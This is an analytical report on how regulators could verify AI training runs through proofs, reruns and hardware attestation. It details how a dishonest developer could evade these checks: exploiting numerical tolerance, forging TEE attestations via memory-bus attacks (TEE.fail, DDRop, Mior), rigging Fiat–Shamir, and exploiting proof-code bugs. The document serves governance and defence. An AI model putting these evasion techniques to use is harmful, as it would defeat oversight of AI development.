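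Tolerance makes cheating easier. Suppose the prover's claim is wrong by Δ. The polynomial it sends must then differ from the true one by some e(X) with e(0) + e(1) = Δ. It could choose

e(X) = Δ·(2X − 1)²/2.

In ordinary sumcheck, this helps only if the random challenge is exactly 1/2, where e is zero. With a tolerance, a challenge near 1/2 is enough. A random challenge between 0 and 1 has a 10% chance of falling between 0.45 and 0.55, where the error shrinks to at most 0.5% of Δ. The prover can repeat this in every round until the error is smaller than δ.

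To prevent this, δ must be far smaller than the errors the verifier wants to catch. In an example with about a billion terms, Bitan and colleagues found that limiting a cheat's chance of success to one half takes 111 extra bits of precision. Reducing it to about one in a billion takes 227 extra bits and many more possible challenges than the example's 240. FP32 has only 24 bits of precision, so the prover would need much more precise arithmetic than the GPU used in training.

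The protocol is also only one part of a proof system. Bitan and colleagues leave open how to combine it with polynomial commitments that tolerate errors and how to extend it to computations with many layers. The protocol would show only that a matrix product is approximately right, so the developer could still make small changes.

### Rerunning steps instead of proving them

If the developer is willing to show its data and weights to an auditor, the auditor can rerun the training. The main difficulty is that different types of GPU round differently, so even an honest rerun drifts from the original.

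*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solves this by recording how the developer rounded. The developer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Two GPUs usually round to the same number, but not if their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded when a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. With three types of GPU, the reruns matched exactly for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

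If the final weights don't match, the two sides compare Merkle trees of their checkpoints and use binary search to find where they first disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then reruns only the disputed part of the training. A developer could try to steer the model by logging rounding choices that suit it, but the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so the developer would have little opportunity to do this.

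The auditor can save more work by rerunning only a sample. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into intervals, and a committee reruns a random selection of them. The committee compares gradients and accepts differences up to three times the largest seen in honest runs on different GPUs. In one test, a cheating trainer changed 86% of the predictions it targeted when it faced no checks, and none when it had to keep its gradients within the accepted range.

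For a modelled run of a million steps, rerunning 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the total computation. The trained part of the model had 24.9 million parameters. The scheme also requires an honest majority on the committee and a deposit that the trainer loses if it fails the check.

With intervals of 2,000 steps, the committee reruns 25 of the 500 intervals, so a burst of 1,000 altered steps inside one interval has a 95% chance of going undetected. If the committee instead reran the same number of steps individually, scattered over the whole run, it would almost certainly detect the burst. But the trainer would have to store 90.6 TiB of checkpoints instead of 46.5 GiB, and loading and checking them would raise the total computation to about 16 times that of ordinary training. If the trainer hid the burst in a single false step, either method would have a 5% chance of finding it, about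 ten times the chance from 4,600 zero-knowledge proofs.

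## What hardware attestation establishes about a training run, and whom it trusts

With trusted hardware, the training server signs a report of which program it ran, so nobody has to rerun the training or produce a cryptographic proof of it. On a server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia GPUs, for example, the developer's training program runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), which is a trusted execution environment (TEE) large enough to hold a whole operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

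### From startup to the regulator's check

When the VM starts, a piece of Intel firmware called the TDX module hashes the VM's initial memory and stores the result as the launch measurement. At that point the memory usually holds little more than a boot program. The boot program hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for the training program. Engineers call this measured boot. The TDX module keeps the later hashes in registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. Adding a component changes a register from R to

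R′ = H(R ‖ H(component)),

so the final value depends on every component and on their order. If the developer starts a different training program, the register ends up with a different value, and the program can't change it back.

The GPUs sign their own reports with keys that Nvidia has certified. A GPU's report covers its firmware and security settings but not the training program, because the VM sends the GPU its work piece by piece. The program in the VM therefore has to check the GPU reports before sending any data, and the regulator relies on the processor's report to know that the right program checked them.

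The regulator then sends a random number, which prevents the developer from reusing an old report. The VM puts a hash of this number, and of anything else the program reports, into a 64-byte field. An Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the field together with the measurements. A second Intel program certifies the quoting enclave's key with a key specific to that processor, and Intel certifies the processor's key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) identifies this second program as the single source of trust for attestation in both TDX and SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual programs. AMD's chain is shorter because a security co-processor on the chip signs the report directly.

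To check the report, the regulator follows the certificates up to Intel's and Nvidia's root keys. It confirms that the firmware is current and that debugging is off, since a debugger could read or change the VM's memory. Finally, it compares the random number and the measurements with the values it expects.

The regulator can calculate the expected measurements itself if it has the source code and can build identical files from it. This is harder on a rented server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the large cloud providers. Google publishes and signs the boot firmware for its confidential VMs but doesn't publish the source code, so a customer can confirm that the VM started with Google's file but can't easily find out what the file does. On Microsoft's Azure, the TDX launch measurement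 covers Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and the customer's own measurements come through that software.

At startup, the host gives the VM a set of tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain code that the operating system runs. According to the same post, Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables. The boot firmware could therefore match its expected hash while the VM runs unchecked code from the tables.

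### What a launch measurement leaves out

Suppose the training script is

```
settings = read("loss.json")
data     = read("/data/corpus")
weights  = train(data, settings)
save(weights)
```

The measurements cover these four lines and any libraries in the measured image. They don't cover the contents of `loss.json` or the corpus, because the script opens those files only after measurement. Between runs, the developer could change `loss.json` from ordinary next-token prediction to a loss that also rewards recommending the developer's products, or copy the virology papers into the corpus, and the measurements would stay the same.

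The script can close this gap by hashing its inputs and outputs and including them in the report:

```
report(H(settings), H(data), H(start_weights), H(weights))
```

The regulator now has a signed link between a particular dataset, loss and model. As with any commitment, each hash should include a secret random string.

The script also has to train on the same copy of the data that it hashed. If it hashes the files on disk and reads them again later, the developer can swap them in between. A frontier dataset is too large to keep in the VM's memory, so the script would instead load one batch at a time and check each against a Merkle root. This takes little computation, since one processor core hashing 1 GB per second could hash 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each (60 TB) in about 17 hours.

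Someone then has to read the code and confirm that nothing else affects the training. A library that the script loads from an unmeasured disk could replace the loss function, and a later download could add documents. If the script fetches data from a publisher's website, the TEE can show that the data came from that site but, as Allen and colleagues point out, not that the data is correct.

Keeping the loss in a file also lets the developer hide it from the people who review the code. As with a hidden loss in a proof of training, the regulator then needs evidence that the loss follows some public rule, such as a limit on the weight of any reward term. The measured script can enforce such a rule with a few lines of ordinary code that exit before training if the settings break the rule.

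### Restarts and clusters

A run that lasts 90 days will stop and restart many times. Each restart is a new launch, in which the script resumes from a checkpoint on a disk that the developer controls. The launches therefore have to form a chain, as step proofs do. The script reports the hash of every checkpoint it saves and resumes only from a checkpoint whose hash an earlier attested launch reported, so the developer can't train a checkpoint on forbidden documents between launches and then continue the run from it.

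Such a chain still allows rejection sampling, because the developer can go back to an old checkpoint and continue with a different seed. Preventing this requires a record outside the developer's control, in which each new checkpoint replaces the last.

Large runs also use many servers, which constantly exchange gradients. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs with eight in each server has 2,048 servers. Each server has to check the attestations of the servers it works with, because a single unprotected one could corrupt the whole run. If the cluster averages the gradients from all 2,048 servers, the unprotected server can compute a gradient on forbidden data and multiply it by 2,048 so that it keeps its full effect after averaging. A developer that can forge one server's attestation may therefore not need to break into the others.

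### Who has to be trusted

| Who | What the regulator relies on them for |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | Chips and firmware without exploitable flaws, and signing keys that certify only genuine chips |
| Whoever controls the building | Keeping people with tools away from the servers |
| The cloud provider, if the server is rented | Boot firmware and other software beneath the developer's system |
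| Reviewers of the training program | Finding every input that could change the result |
| Governments with power over the vendors | Not forcing a vendor to hand over keys or certify a fake chip |

The vendors' firmware has had serious flaws. In August 2026, Intel released updates for vulnerabilities in the TDX module that could leak information or give an attacker extra privileges, and rated the advisory high severity (Intel, 2026). A regulator can require the updated firmware from then on, but if it accepted a report from an affected server in June, it can't tell from the update whether the developer was already exploiting one of them.

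The regulator has to trust whoever holds the vendor's keys, even if the vendor's chips work perfectly. Anyone with Intel's certificate-signing key could create a key for a processor that doesn't exist and use it to sign any measurement. The regulator's software would accept the result because the signatures would be valid.

Attestation also doesn't establish where a server is or who has access to it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that a TDX report from a hosting company looks the same as one from an attacker's garage. Intel has designed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would help a customer who trusts the operator, but it would do little for a regulator if the developer owns the data centre, because the signature would come from the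 party under investigation.

A related weakness affects anyone who sends secrets to a TEE, such as a publisher that wants to deliver licensed text directly to the training program. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on encrypted connections that include an attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and in all seven an attacker could trick the publisher into checking a genuine server and then encrypting its data to a compromised one.

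### Physical attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a cheap device connected between a server's processor and its memory. One of them, WireTap, was disclosed in September and used equipment that cost less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap researchers obtained a key for signing SGX attestations in under 45 minutes. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

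Battering RAM used a module that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, reports that the attack extracted sensitive information from protected servers. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with all the latest security updates. With these keys, they could sign SGX or TDX reports for programs running without any protection. Intel's standard verification gave its highest trust level to a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements.

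Chuang and colleagues also undermined Nvidia's attestations without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. The processor's report should have ruled this out by showing that a trustworthy program had checked the GPU, but they could forge that report. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential VM, which is a serious leak but not the same as obtaining AMD's attestation key.

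A developer with a stolen attestation key can answer any random number the regulator sends and report any program, dataset hash or weights, without using the TEE again. If the theft stays secret, the regulator can't distinguish forged reports from honest ones, including reports it received before it became suspicious.

Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this type are outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms in the new research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure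 enclaves*.

AMD has made at least one exception, releasing firmware fixes for an attack it considered outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack, which targets the security co-processor and also requires physical access.

The memory attacks are harder to fix because they exploit the design of the encryption. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up some protections when it increased the memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. The newer encryption is deterministic, so the same data can produce the same encrypted text, which lets an observer recognise repetitions. Intel has indicated that it can't fix this on existing processors with an update. Large-scale training needs the larger memory, so developers can't go back to the older design.

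### Attacks published in 2026

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from about $159 of parts that makes a server keep old data in memory when it should have stored new data. The encryption doesn't detect this because it checks that data is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The attack affected TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can then do everything in software.

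On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the launch measurement of a VM they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. A dishonest developer would want this attack, because the developer already owns the VM and only needs it to look like a different one. The attack worked in both TDX's default mode and its stricter one. Reading another customer's VM worked only in the default mode, but that ability matters more to a developer who rents servers than to a regulator.

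Other attacks in 2026 required no physical tampering. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, used software to access the memory of AMD's confidential VMs and forge their attestation reports. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two more attacks on SEV-SNP. With Mior, researchers at ETH Zurich gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so AMD's co-processor signed a false report. They could also read and change a protected VM's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Skyfall leaked secrets, including a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but the published results don't include forged reports.

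| Attack | Products affected in tests | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access |
| Battering RAM | Servers with DDR4, including Intel SGX | Limited physical access |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the server's software |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the server's software |
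| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor, the software that runs the VMs |

A developer that runs its own data centre has everything in the right-hand column. It controls the guards and cameras that keep strangers away from the servers.

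AMD treated Mior and Skyfall differently from the physical attacks because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host. It released fixes for both, dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers more firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. The Mior team tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but considers the two previous generations potentially affected.

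To guard against physical attacks, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from specific processors in places known to be secure. A regulator could apply this to training by inspecting the servers, recording their identities and sealing the racks. The regulator would then depend on the seals and inspections as well as the cryptography. *AViD Workshop 2026* also calls for enclosures that prevent tampering, or at least detect and record it.

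### When the verifier is a rival state

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep certain biological data out of frontier training runs, and each wants to verify that the other complies. An American developer sends Chinese inspectors an attestation signed by Intel and Nvidia hardware. Both vendors are American, so the inspectors have to consider whether the US government could have obtained a signing key or ordered a vendor to certify a fake chip. They couldn't detect either from the attestation, because a false certificate made with the real key passes the same checks as a genuine one.

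*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises a version of this concern about national security letters, which are US government demands for records that can come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The post argues that such a letter could force a vendor to disclose the keys of individual processors, but calls this speculative because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep those keys. It is also a stretch to assume that a demand for records would cover keys. But the Chinese inspectors would have to consider every power the US government has, including secret ones, and the vendors' assurances wouldn't settle the question.

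When a Chinese developer uses American chips, American inspectors may trust the vendors, but the Chinese state can bring any equipment it likes into the building that houses the servers. University researchers forged attestations with parts that cost a few hundred dollars, so a government laboratory could presumably do at least as well. If the developer used Chinese chips instead, the Americans would have to trust both the vendor and whoever controls the building.

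*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from hardware in an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own against a well-resourced state. It describes outside measurements, such as power use, as harder to manipulate in some ways. Similarly, Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that none of the 20 mechanisms studied for controlling models in use was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

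Open hardware could reduce the dependence on one country's vendors, because both sides could inspect the design and samples of the finished chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one such effort, the Trustless TEE Initiative. Its plans include a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it, so probing the chip would tend to destroy the key. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full TEE still needs a feasibility study.

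### What encryption adds to training time

Signing a report takes very little time, even on a large cluster. Most of the overhead of confidential training comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips, so it depends heavily on the number of GPUs and how they communicate.

Training on a single GPU moves little data into or out of it. A batch of 131,072 tokens takes up about 0.5 MB at four bytes per token, and the weights, activations and gradients can stay in the GPU's own memory. Saving a checkpoint moves more data, about 10 GB for the weights and Adam's two averages in a model with 1 billion parameters. If encryption limited the transfer to 10 GB per second, saving a checkpoint every hour would add about 0.03% to the training time.

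With several GPUs, the gradients also have to move at every step. In the usual method, each of n GPUs sends

2(n − 1)/n · G

bytes, where G is the size of the gradient. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients, G is 14 GB, so each of eight GPUs sends 24.5 GB per step. The direct links between Nvidia's H100s can carry this in about 0.05 seconds. If encryption reduced the speed to 25 GB per second, it would take about one second. A step with two seconds of arithmetic would then take about 45% longer, unless the GPUs could calculate and communicate at the same time. With four times as many tokens per step, the increase would fall to about 11%.

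These speeds are only illustrative, and GPUs that encrypt their links at full speed would avoid most of the delay. But the example shows why a low overhead on one GPU doesn't imply a low overhead on a cluster, which frontier models need. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights and Adam's averages take up about 4 TB. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the developer needs at least seven servers before counting activations and gradients. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training of the most powerful models, whose weights alone take up several terabytes.

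## The two guarantees compared on one training claim

A regulator can accept a proof of training without trusting a chip vendor, but must trust that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the proof software is correct. Both assumptions can fail, though in different ways from attestation.

### What makes a commitment binding

Many provers commit to data and weights using elliptic curves. *zkLLMPoT*, for example, uses the curve BLS12-381. Adding a point G on the curve to itself h times gives another point, H = h·G. Computing H is easy, but recovering h from G and H is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody has published a practical way to solve on a curve like this one.

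In the simplest commitment of this kind, the developer hides a number m with a secret random number r by publishing

C = m·G + r·H.

Suppose the curve is tiny, with multipliers that wrap around at 101, and a dishonest developer has discovered that h = 7. The developer commits to m = 5 with r = 10, which gives C = (5 + 7·10)·G = 75·G. It can later open the same commitment as m = 12 with r = 9, because 12 + 7·9 is also 75. If 5 is a weight trained on D and 12 is the same weight after training on the virology papers, the developer can prove that training on D produced 5 and then release the model with 12.

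Breaking the curve would let the developer lie about its data, but it wouldn't reveal the data to anyone. An outsider who knows h can work out that m + 7r = 75, but every possible m fits exactly one r, so the equation gives no information about m. Cryptographers call this perfect hiding.

Other parts of a proof may hide their values less securely. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking answers from commercial language models, generates its random masks with the cipher AES-256, so the secrecy of its proofs also depends on AES.

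Some elliptic-curve systems need a trusted setup as well. To commit to a polynomial f, the prover publishes f(τ)·G, where τ is a number nobody should know. If τ is 5, the polynomials 3 + 2X and 8 + X have the same commitment because both equal 13 at X = 5, and anyone who knew τ could swap one for the other. Usually, many people contribute to τ, which stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their share. In a US–Chinese agreement, each side could contribute and would then have to trust only itself.

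Hash-based commitments use neither curves nor a secret τ. They are binding as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. They also avoid the long-term threat that a large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms. Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, describe their hash-based proof of the backward pass as secure against quantum attacks. But using hashes does not by itself establish quantum security. Song's system is also hash-based, and Song does not claim quantum security for it.

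### The December 2026 announcement

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that tests of unreleased models had led each company to discover weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These are mathematical flaws, not bugs in particular software. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods.

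The announcement leaves unclear whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, let alone the curves that provers use, so it doesn't establish that proofs of training are broken. Attestation could be exposed too, because Intel and AMD sign their reports with elliptic-curve signatures. If those signatures were broken, a developer could forge a report without tampering with a chip.

The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Those standards cover encryption and signatures, so chip vendors could adopt one for attestation, but none can replace a zero-knowledge proof. Provers worried about elliptic curves would have to move to hash-based commitments. One NIST standard relies only on hash functions, which is mildly reassuring, but many provers use newer hash functions, such as Poseidon, that the standard doesn't include.

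The announcement also matters because AI developers found the weaknesses before the public did. They say they promptly told the US government, but a less honest developer could keep such a discovery secret and use it to forge proofs. The regulator would have no reason to doubt those proofs until someone else found the same weakness.

### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

The usual security argument for the Fiat–Shamir method assumes that the hash function generating the verifier's challenges is perfectly random, which no real hash function is. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* showed that, for many well-studied protocols, a standard type of argument cannot prove the method sound from ordinary cryptographic assumptions.

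*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) turned this theoretical gap into an attack on a widely used type of proof based on GKR, which uses sumcheck to verify a computation layer by layer, starting from the output. For any hash function, the attacker can construct a computation and a proof that the verifier accepts even though the claimed output is false.

The attack relies on a computation that calculates the hash itself and so learns the challenge in advance. Suppose a computation has two outputs, a and b, and the prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier compares the real and claimed outputs at the challenge r, using

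(1 − r)·a + r·b.

The rigged computation calculates r and outputs a = r and b = r − 1. If r is 4, the outputs are 4 and 3, and the formula gives (−3)·4 + 4·3 = 0. The claimed outputs also give 0, so the verifier sees no difference, and the prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

For any computation and any output they choose, Khovratovich and colleagues can write a second computation that always gives the same results as the original but also has an acceptable proof of that output. A reviewer therefore can't rule out the attack by checking what the computation does, and has to examine how it is written.

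This limits the danger for training, because the developer cannot insert the rigged part if the regulator publishes the exact equations for gradient descent. The developer has more freedom if the training procedure is secret and a general-purpose program runs it. Recursive proofs need extra care because they contain the Fiat–Shamir hash by design. Kaizen combines recursion with GKR-style proofs, but a cheating developer would still need some control over how the training step is written.

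Cryptographers had mixed responses. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the situations are still "highly contrived". *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) is harsher, warning that the idealised hash model can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

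A regulator can avoid the problem by sending its own random challenges. But it then has to take part while the developer makes the proof, and other regulators can't rely on the result because the developer and the first regulator could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

Even with a good hash function, a developer working alone can keep changing its commitments slightly until it gets a favourable challenge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving language-model answers, allows for this with an error of 2^−103 per attempt. After 2^64 attempts, the developer's chance of success would be about 2^−39, or one in 550 billion.

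### Bugs in proof software

Ordinary programming mistakes have broken proof systems more directly. In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) examine whether implementations are as secure as the theory behind them. The security company Trail of Bits found critical flaws in several implementations, which it named Frozen Heart. Insecure Fiat–Shamir code let users forge proofs (Trail of Bits, republished by malware.news).

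A common mistake is to leave part of the public statement out of the hash. In the earlier matrix example, the correct product was C = [[19,22],[43,50]], and the verifier checked it at the point (2, 3), where its extension is 100. If the software left C out of the hash, the prover would know this point before choosing C. It could then claim the product was [[22,22],[43,49]], because

2·22 − 3·22 − 4·43 + 6·49 = 100.

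The false matrix passes the verifier's check, and the prover can complete the rest of the proof honestly. In a proof of training, the same mistake could let the developer choose the final weights after learning how the verifier will check them.

Small finite fields make provers faster but allow another kind of mistake. The lookup argument adds a fraction 1/(X + s) for every secret value s. In a field of 101 elements, a value that appears 101 times contributes 101/(X + s), which wraps around to 0. The prover could therefore hide a value that isn't in the table by repeating it 101 times. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements, but a 16,384-token input to a 32-billion-parameter model requires about 700 billion lookups. Solberg avoids the problem by splitting the lookups into groups, each with fewer lookups than the field has elements.

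Solberg also built forgeries that exploit wrap-around in the arithmetic. One changed every token that a small test model generated. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if the limit on one number had been looser. Training steps use the same kinds of equations, plus many more in the backward pass and optimizer, so there are more limits to get wrong.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can rule out some of these mistakes. It involves writing a claim about a system and its proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic presents it as a reason to trust FlashProve. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge, but only tested its C++ and CUDA code. An error in translating the protocol into code could therefore still let a false proof through. Song adds that the machine-checked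 proof of zero-knowledge covers single requests but not yet batches.

The same gap appears elsewhere. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues used AI to write most of the Lean proofs for the zero-knowledge protocol in *VEIL*. They warn that people still have to check whether the Lean statements match the published protocol and any software based on it. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and found that they rely on four explicit assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. If one were false, the theorems that depend on it would be unreliable.

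*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs about parts of the production code in Plonky3 and RISC Zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use RISC Zero as the reference system for their training proofs, so this work could eventually benefit their proofs.

The regulator needs strong assurance mainly about the verifier and the equations it enforces. A bug in the developer's proving software can't make a correct verifier accept a false proof, but it can make honest proofs fail or leak secrets through poor masking. The regulator could commission two independent verifiers and require a proof to pass both, but this wouldn't help if both enforced the same wrong equations.

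### One claim under nine problems

Suppose a developer claims that its model was trained on dataset D with loss L. In the table, a full proof covers every step of a public training procedure that includes L. The attested training program reports hashes of the data, loss settings, starting weights and final weights. The regulator holds commitments to D and the final weights.

| Problem | Full proof of training | Hardware attestation | What the regulator can do later |
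|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped batch | The developer can't make a valid proof | The program detects the swap if it checks each batch against the dataset's Merkle root | Reviewers may find that the program lacked the check, but not whether the developer exploited it |
| Changed loss | The developer can't make a valid proof | The hash of the settings changes | Compare the saved hash with the agreed settings |
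| Biased seed | The proof is valid | The report is valid | Require a new run with a seed the regulator chooses |
| Undeclared extra training | The proof covers only declared steps | The report covers only declared launches | Compare the deployed weights with the final hash, if it can get access to them |
| Different deployed model | The training proof is still valid | The training report is still valid | Require evidence about the model in use; past answers are hard to check without a log |
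| Dishonest chip vendor | No effect on whether the proof is correct | A false report passes | Little, unless the vendor's conduct comes to light |
| Stolen attestation key | No effect | A false report passes | Stop accepting the key and reconsider every report it signed |
| Faulty proof code | A false proof may pass | No effect, though attestation software can have its own faults | Recheck saved proofs, or require new ones |
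| Leaked secrets | Weak masking can reveal data or weights | Attacks on the chip can reveal them | Prevent further leaks, but not undo the first |

A proof establishes that training on D with L leads to these weights, while an attestation is a report that a particular chip ran the training program. Song makes a similar point about inference, where a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation but not which GPU did the work. The claim about D and L depends on the mathematical relationship. A limit on total computing power or number of attempts applies to the computation that took place, so a regulator would also need evidence about the hardware.

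The two guarantees differ in where the random seed can come from. An attested program could draw its seed from the chip's random-number generator after hashing the data, but the developer could still restart the program until it drew a seed they liked. A zero-knowledge proof can't produce trustworthy randomness by itself, so someone other than the developer has to supply the seed.

Extra training is harder to hide between declared steps than before or after them, because both methods can link each checkpoint to the next. Neither method can detect a separate run on other machines.

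Checking the deployed model takes much less work with attestation. Song cites tests in which an H100's trusted environment reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to generate it, and the proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable also requires the provider to run an integer version of the model, which in one test chose the same token as the BF16 version in 86.3% of positions.

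By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of an answer, while a Sable proof covers the whole answer, including where it stops. Song's system lets the provider's software keep its usual number format and checks a random selection of the work, but at the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation without failing the check.

The two methods differ most in what happens after a failure. Studying an attestation won't expose a vendor that secretly certified a fake chip. Faulty proof code is easier to investigate because anyone can examine the public verifier. As Solberg notes, anyone can check a saved proof later without the weights. If the bug was a missing check in the verifier, regulators can run the corrected version on every proof they kept. If the equations were wrong, the developer needs to make a new proof, which requires the original data and enough information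 to repeat the run. A developer that deleted these can't repair its claim, but the regulator still knows the claim lacks support.

Leaks are the worst case for both methods because the damage is permanent. Sable doesn't hide all the values in its proofs, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. A fine-tuning run that opened the same frozen weights in every step could produce a similar number of proofs, so proofs about secret models need proper masking. With attestation, the risk falls mainly on outsiders who send secrets to the developer's servers and on developers who rent someone else's servers.

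### Cost, timing and old runs

For a frontier model, attestation is currently more practical because it requires far less computation. Encryption and attestation might add a few percent to the GPU time for training, or much more on a badly suited cluster, while proving every step would multiply it by hundreds or thousands. For a small fine-tuning run, a full proof may take only a few days of GPU time, and a developer might accept that to avoid depending on a hardware vendor.

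Attestation is also faster. The regulator can have the report as soon as training ends and check it before the developer releases the model. A proof may arrive much later. The developer can shorten the wait with more GPUs, but recursive systems that handle one step at a time limit how much this helps.

The developer has to choose attestation before training starts, because a chip can't sign a trustworthy report about a run it didn't record. The developer can produce a proof years later if they kept the data, seed and training procedure and can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. The regulator doesn't need to have watched the original run, because whether W = P(D, s) holds doesn't depend on when it is checked.

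Most existing large models don't meet these conditions. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an exact replay needs saved checkpoints together with the state of the optimizer, the data loader and every source of randomness. It also needs a record of the number formats, the GPU programs and the order in which those programs added numbers. Developers who trained without deterministic software may be unable to recover that order.

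If an exact replay is possible, the developer could repeat the whole run inside a trusted environment and get an attestation for the new run. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this would cost another $100 million plus the overhead of encryption. This is far cheaper than a full proof, but it depends on trusting the hardware vendor again. Proving a random sample of the old steps is cheaper still, but the developer would choose which records to supply, and there would be no network record from the original run to contradict them.

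### Which method to develop

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* judged in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs were impractical for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote its conclusion that such proofs "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs", such as long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models. Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025. They reportedly put the overhead at about 500,000 times, and they also objected that a proof would reveal the model's architecture.

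The objection about architecture now looks weaker, since a developer can commit to a private description of the model and prove that it followed that description. Proofs have also become faster. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM was in 2024, although it ran on a newer GPU and proves inference rather than training. But even the lowest measured overhead for a training step is far too high for a frontier run, so Shavit and Baker et al. are still right that proving every step is impractical at that scale.

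Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this criticism of existing proofs but reject trusted chips as the long-term answer. They argue that a handful of companies own the chip designs, and that countries can't base an international agreement on any one company's supply chain. Open hardware would reduce this dependence, but countries would first have to agree on the design, which would take even longer than the six to ten years the researchers expect for new verification chips. Song raises the more immediate limitation that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

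The proposal itself still needs hardware to record network traffic, though taps owned by the auditor would eventually replace network cards that sign their own records. A tap is much simpler than a GPU, and an auditor can choose, inspect and install it. This is an advantage over trusting the developer's chips, but the proposal also needs a proving system that nobody has yet built.

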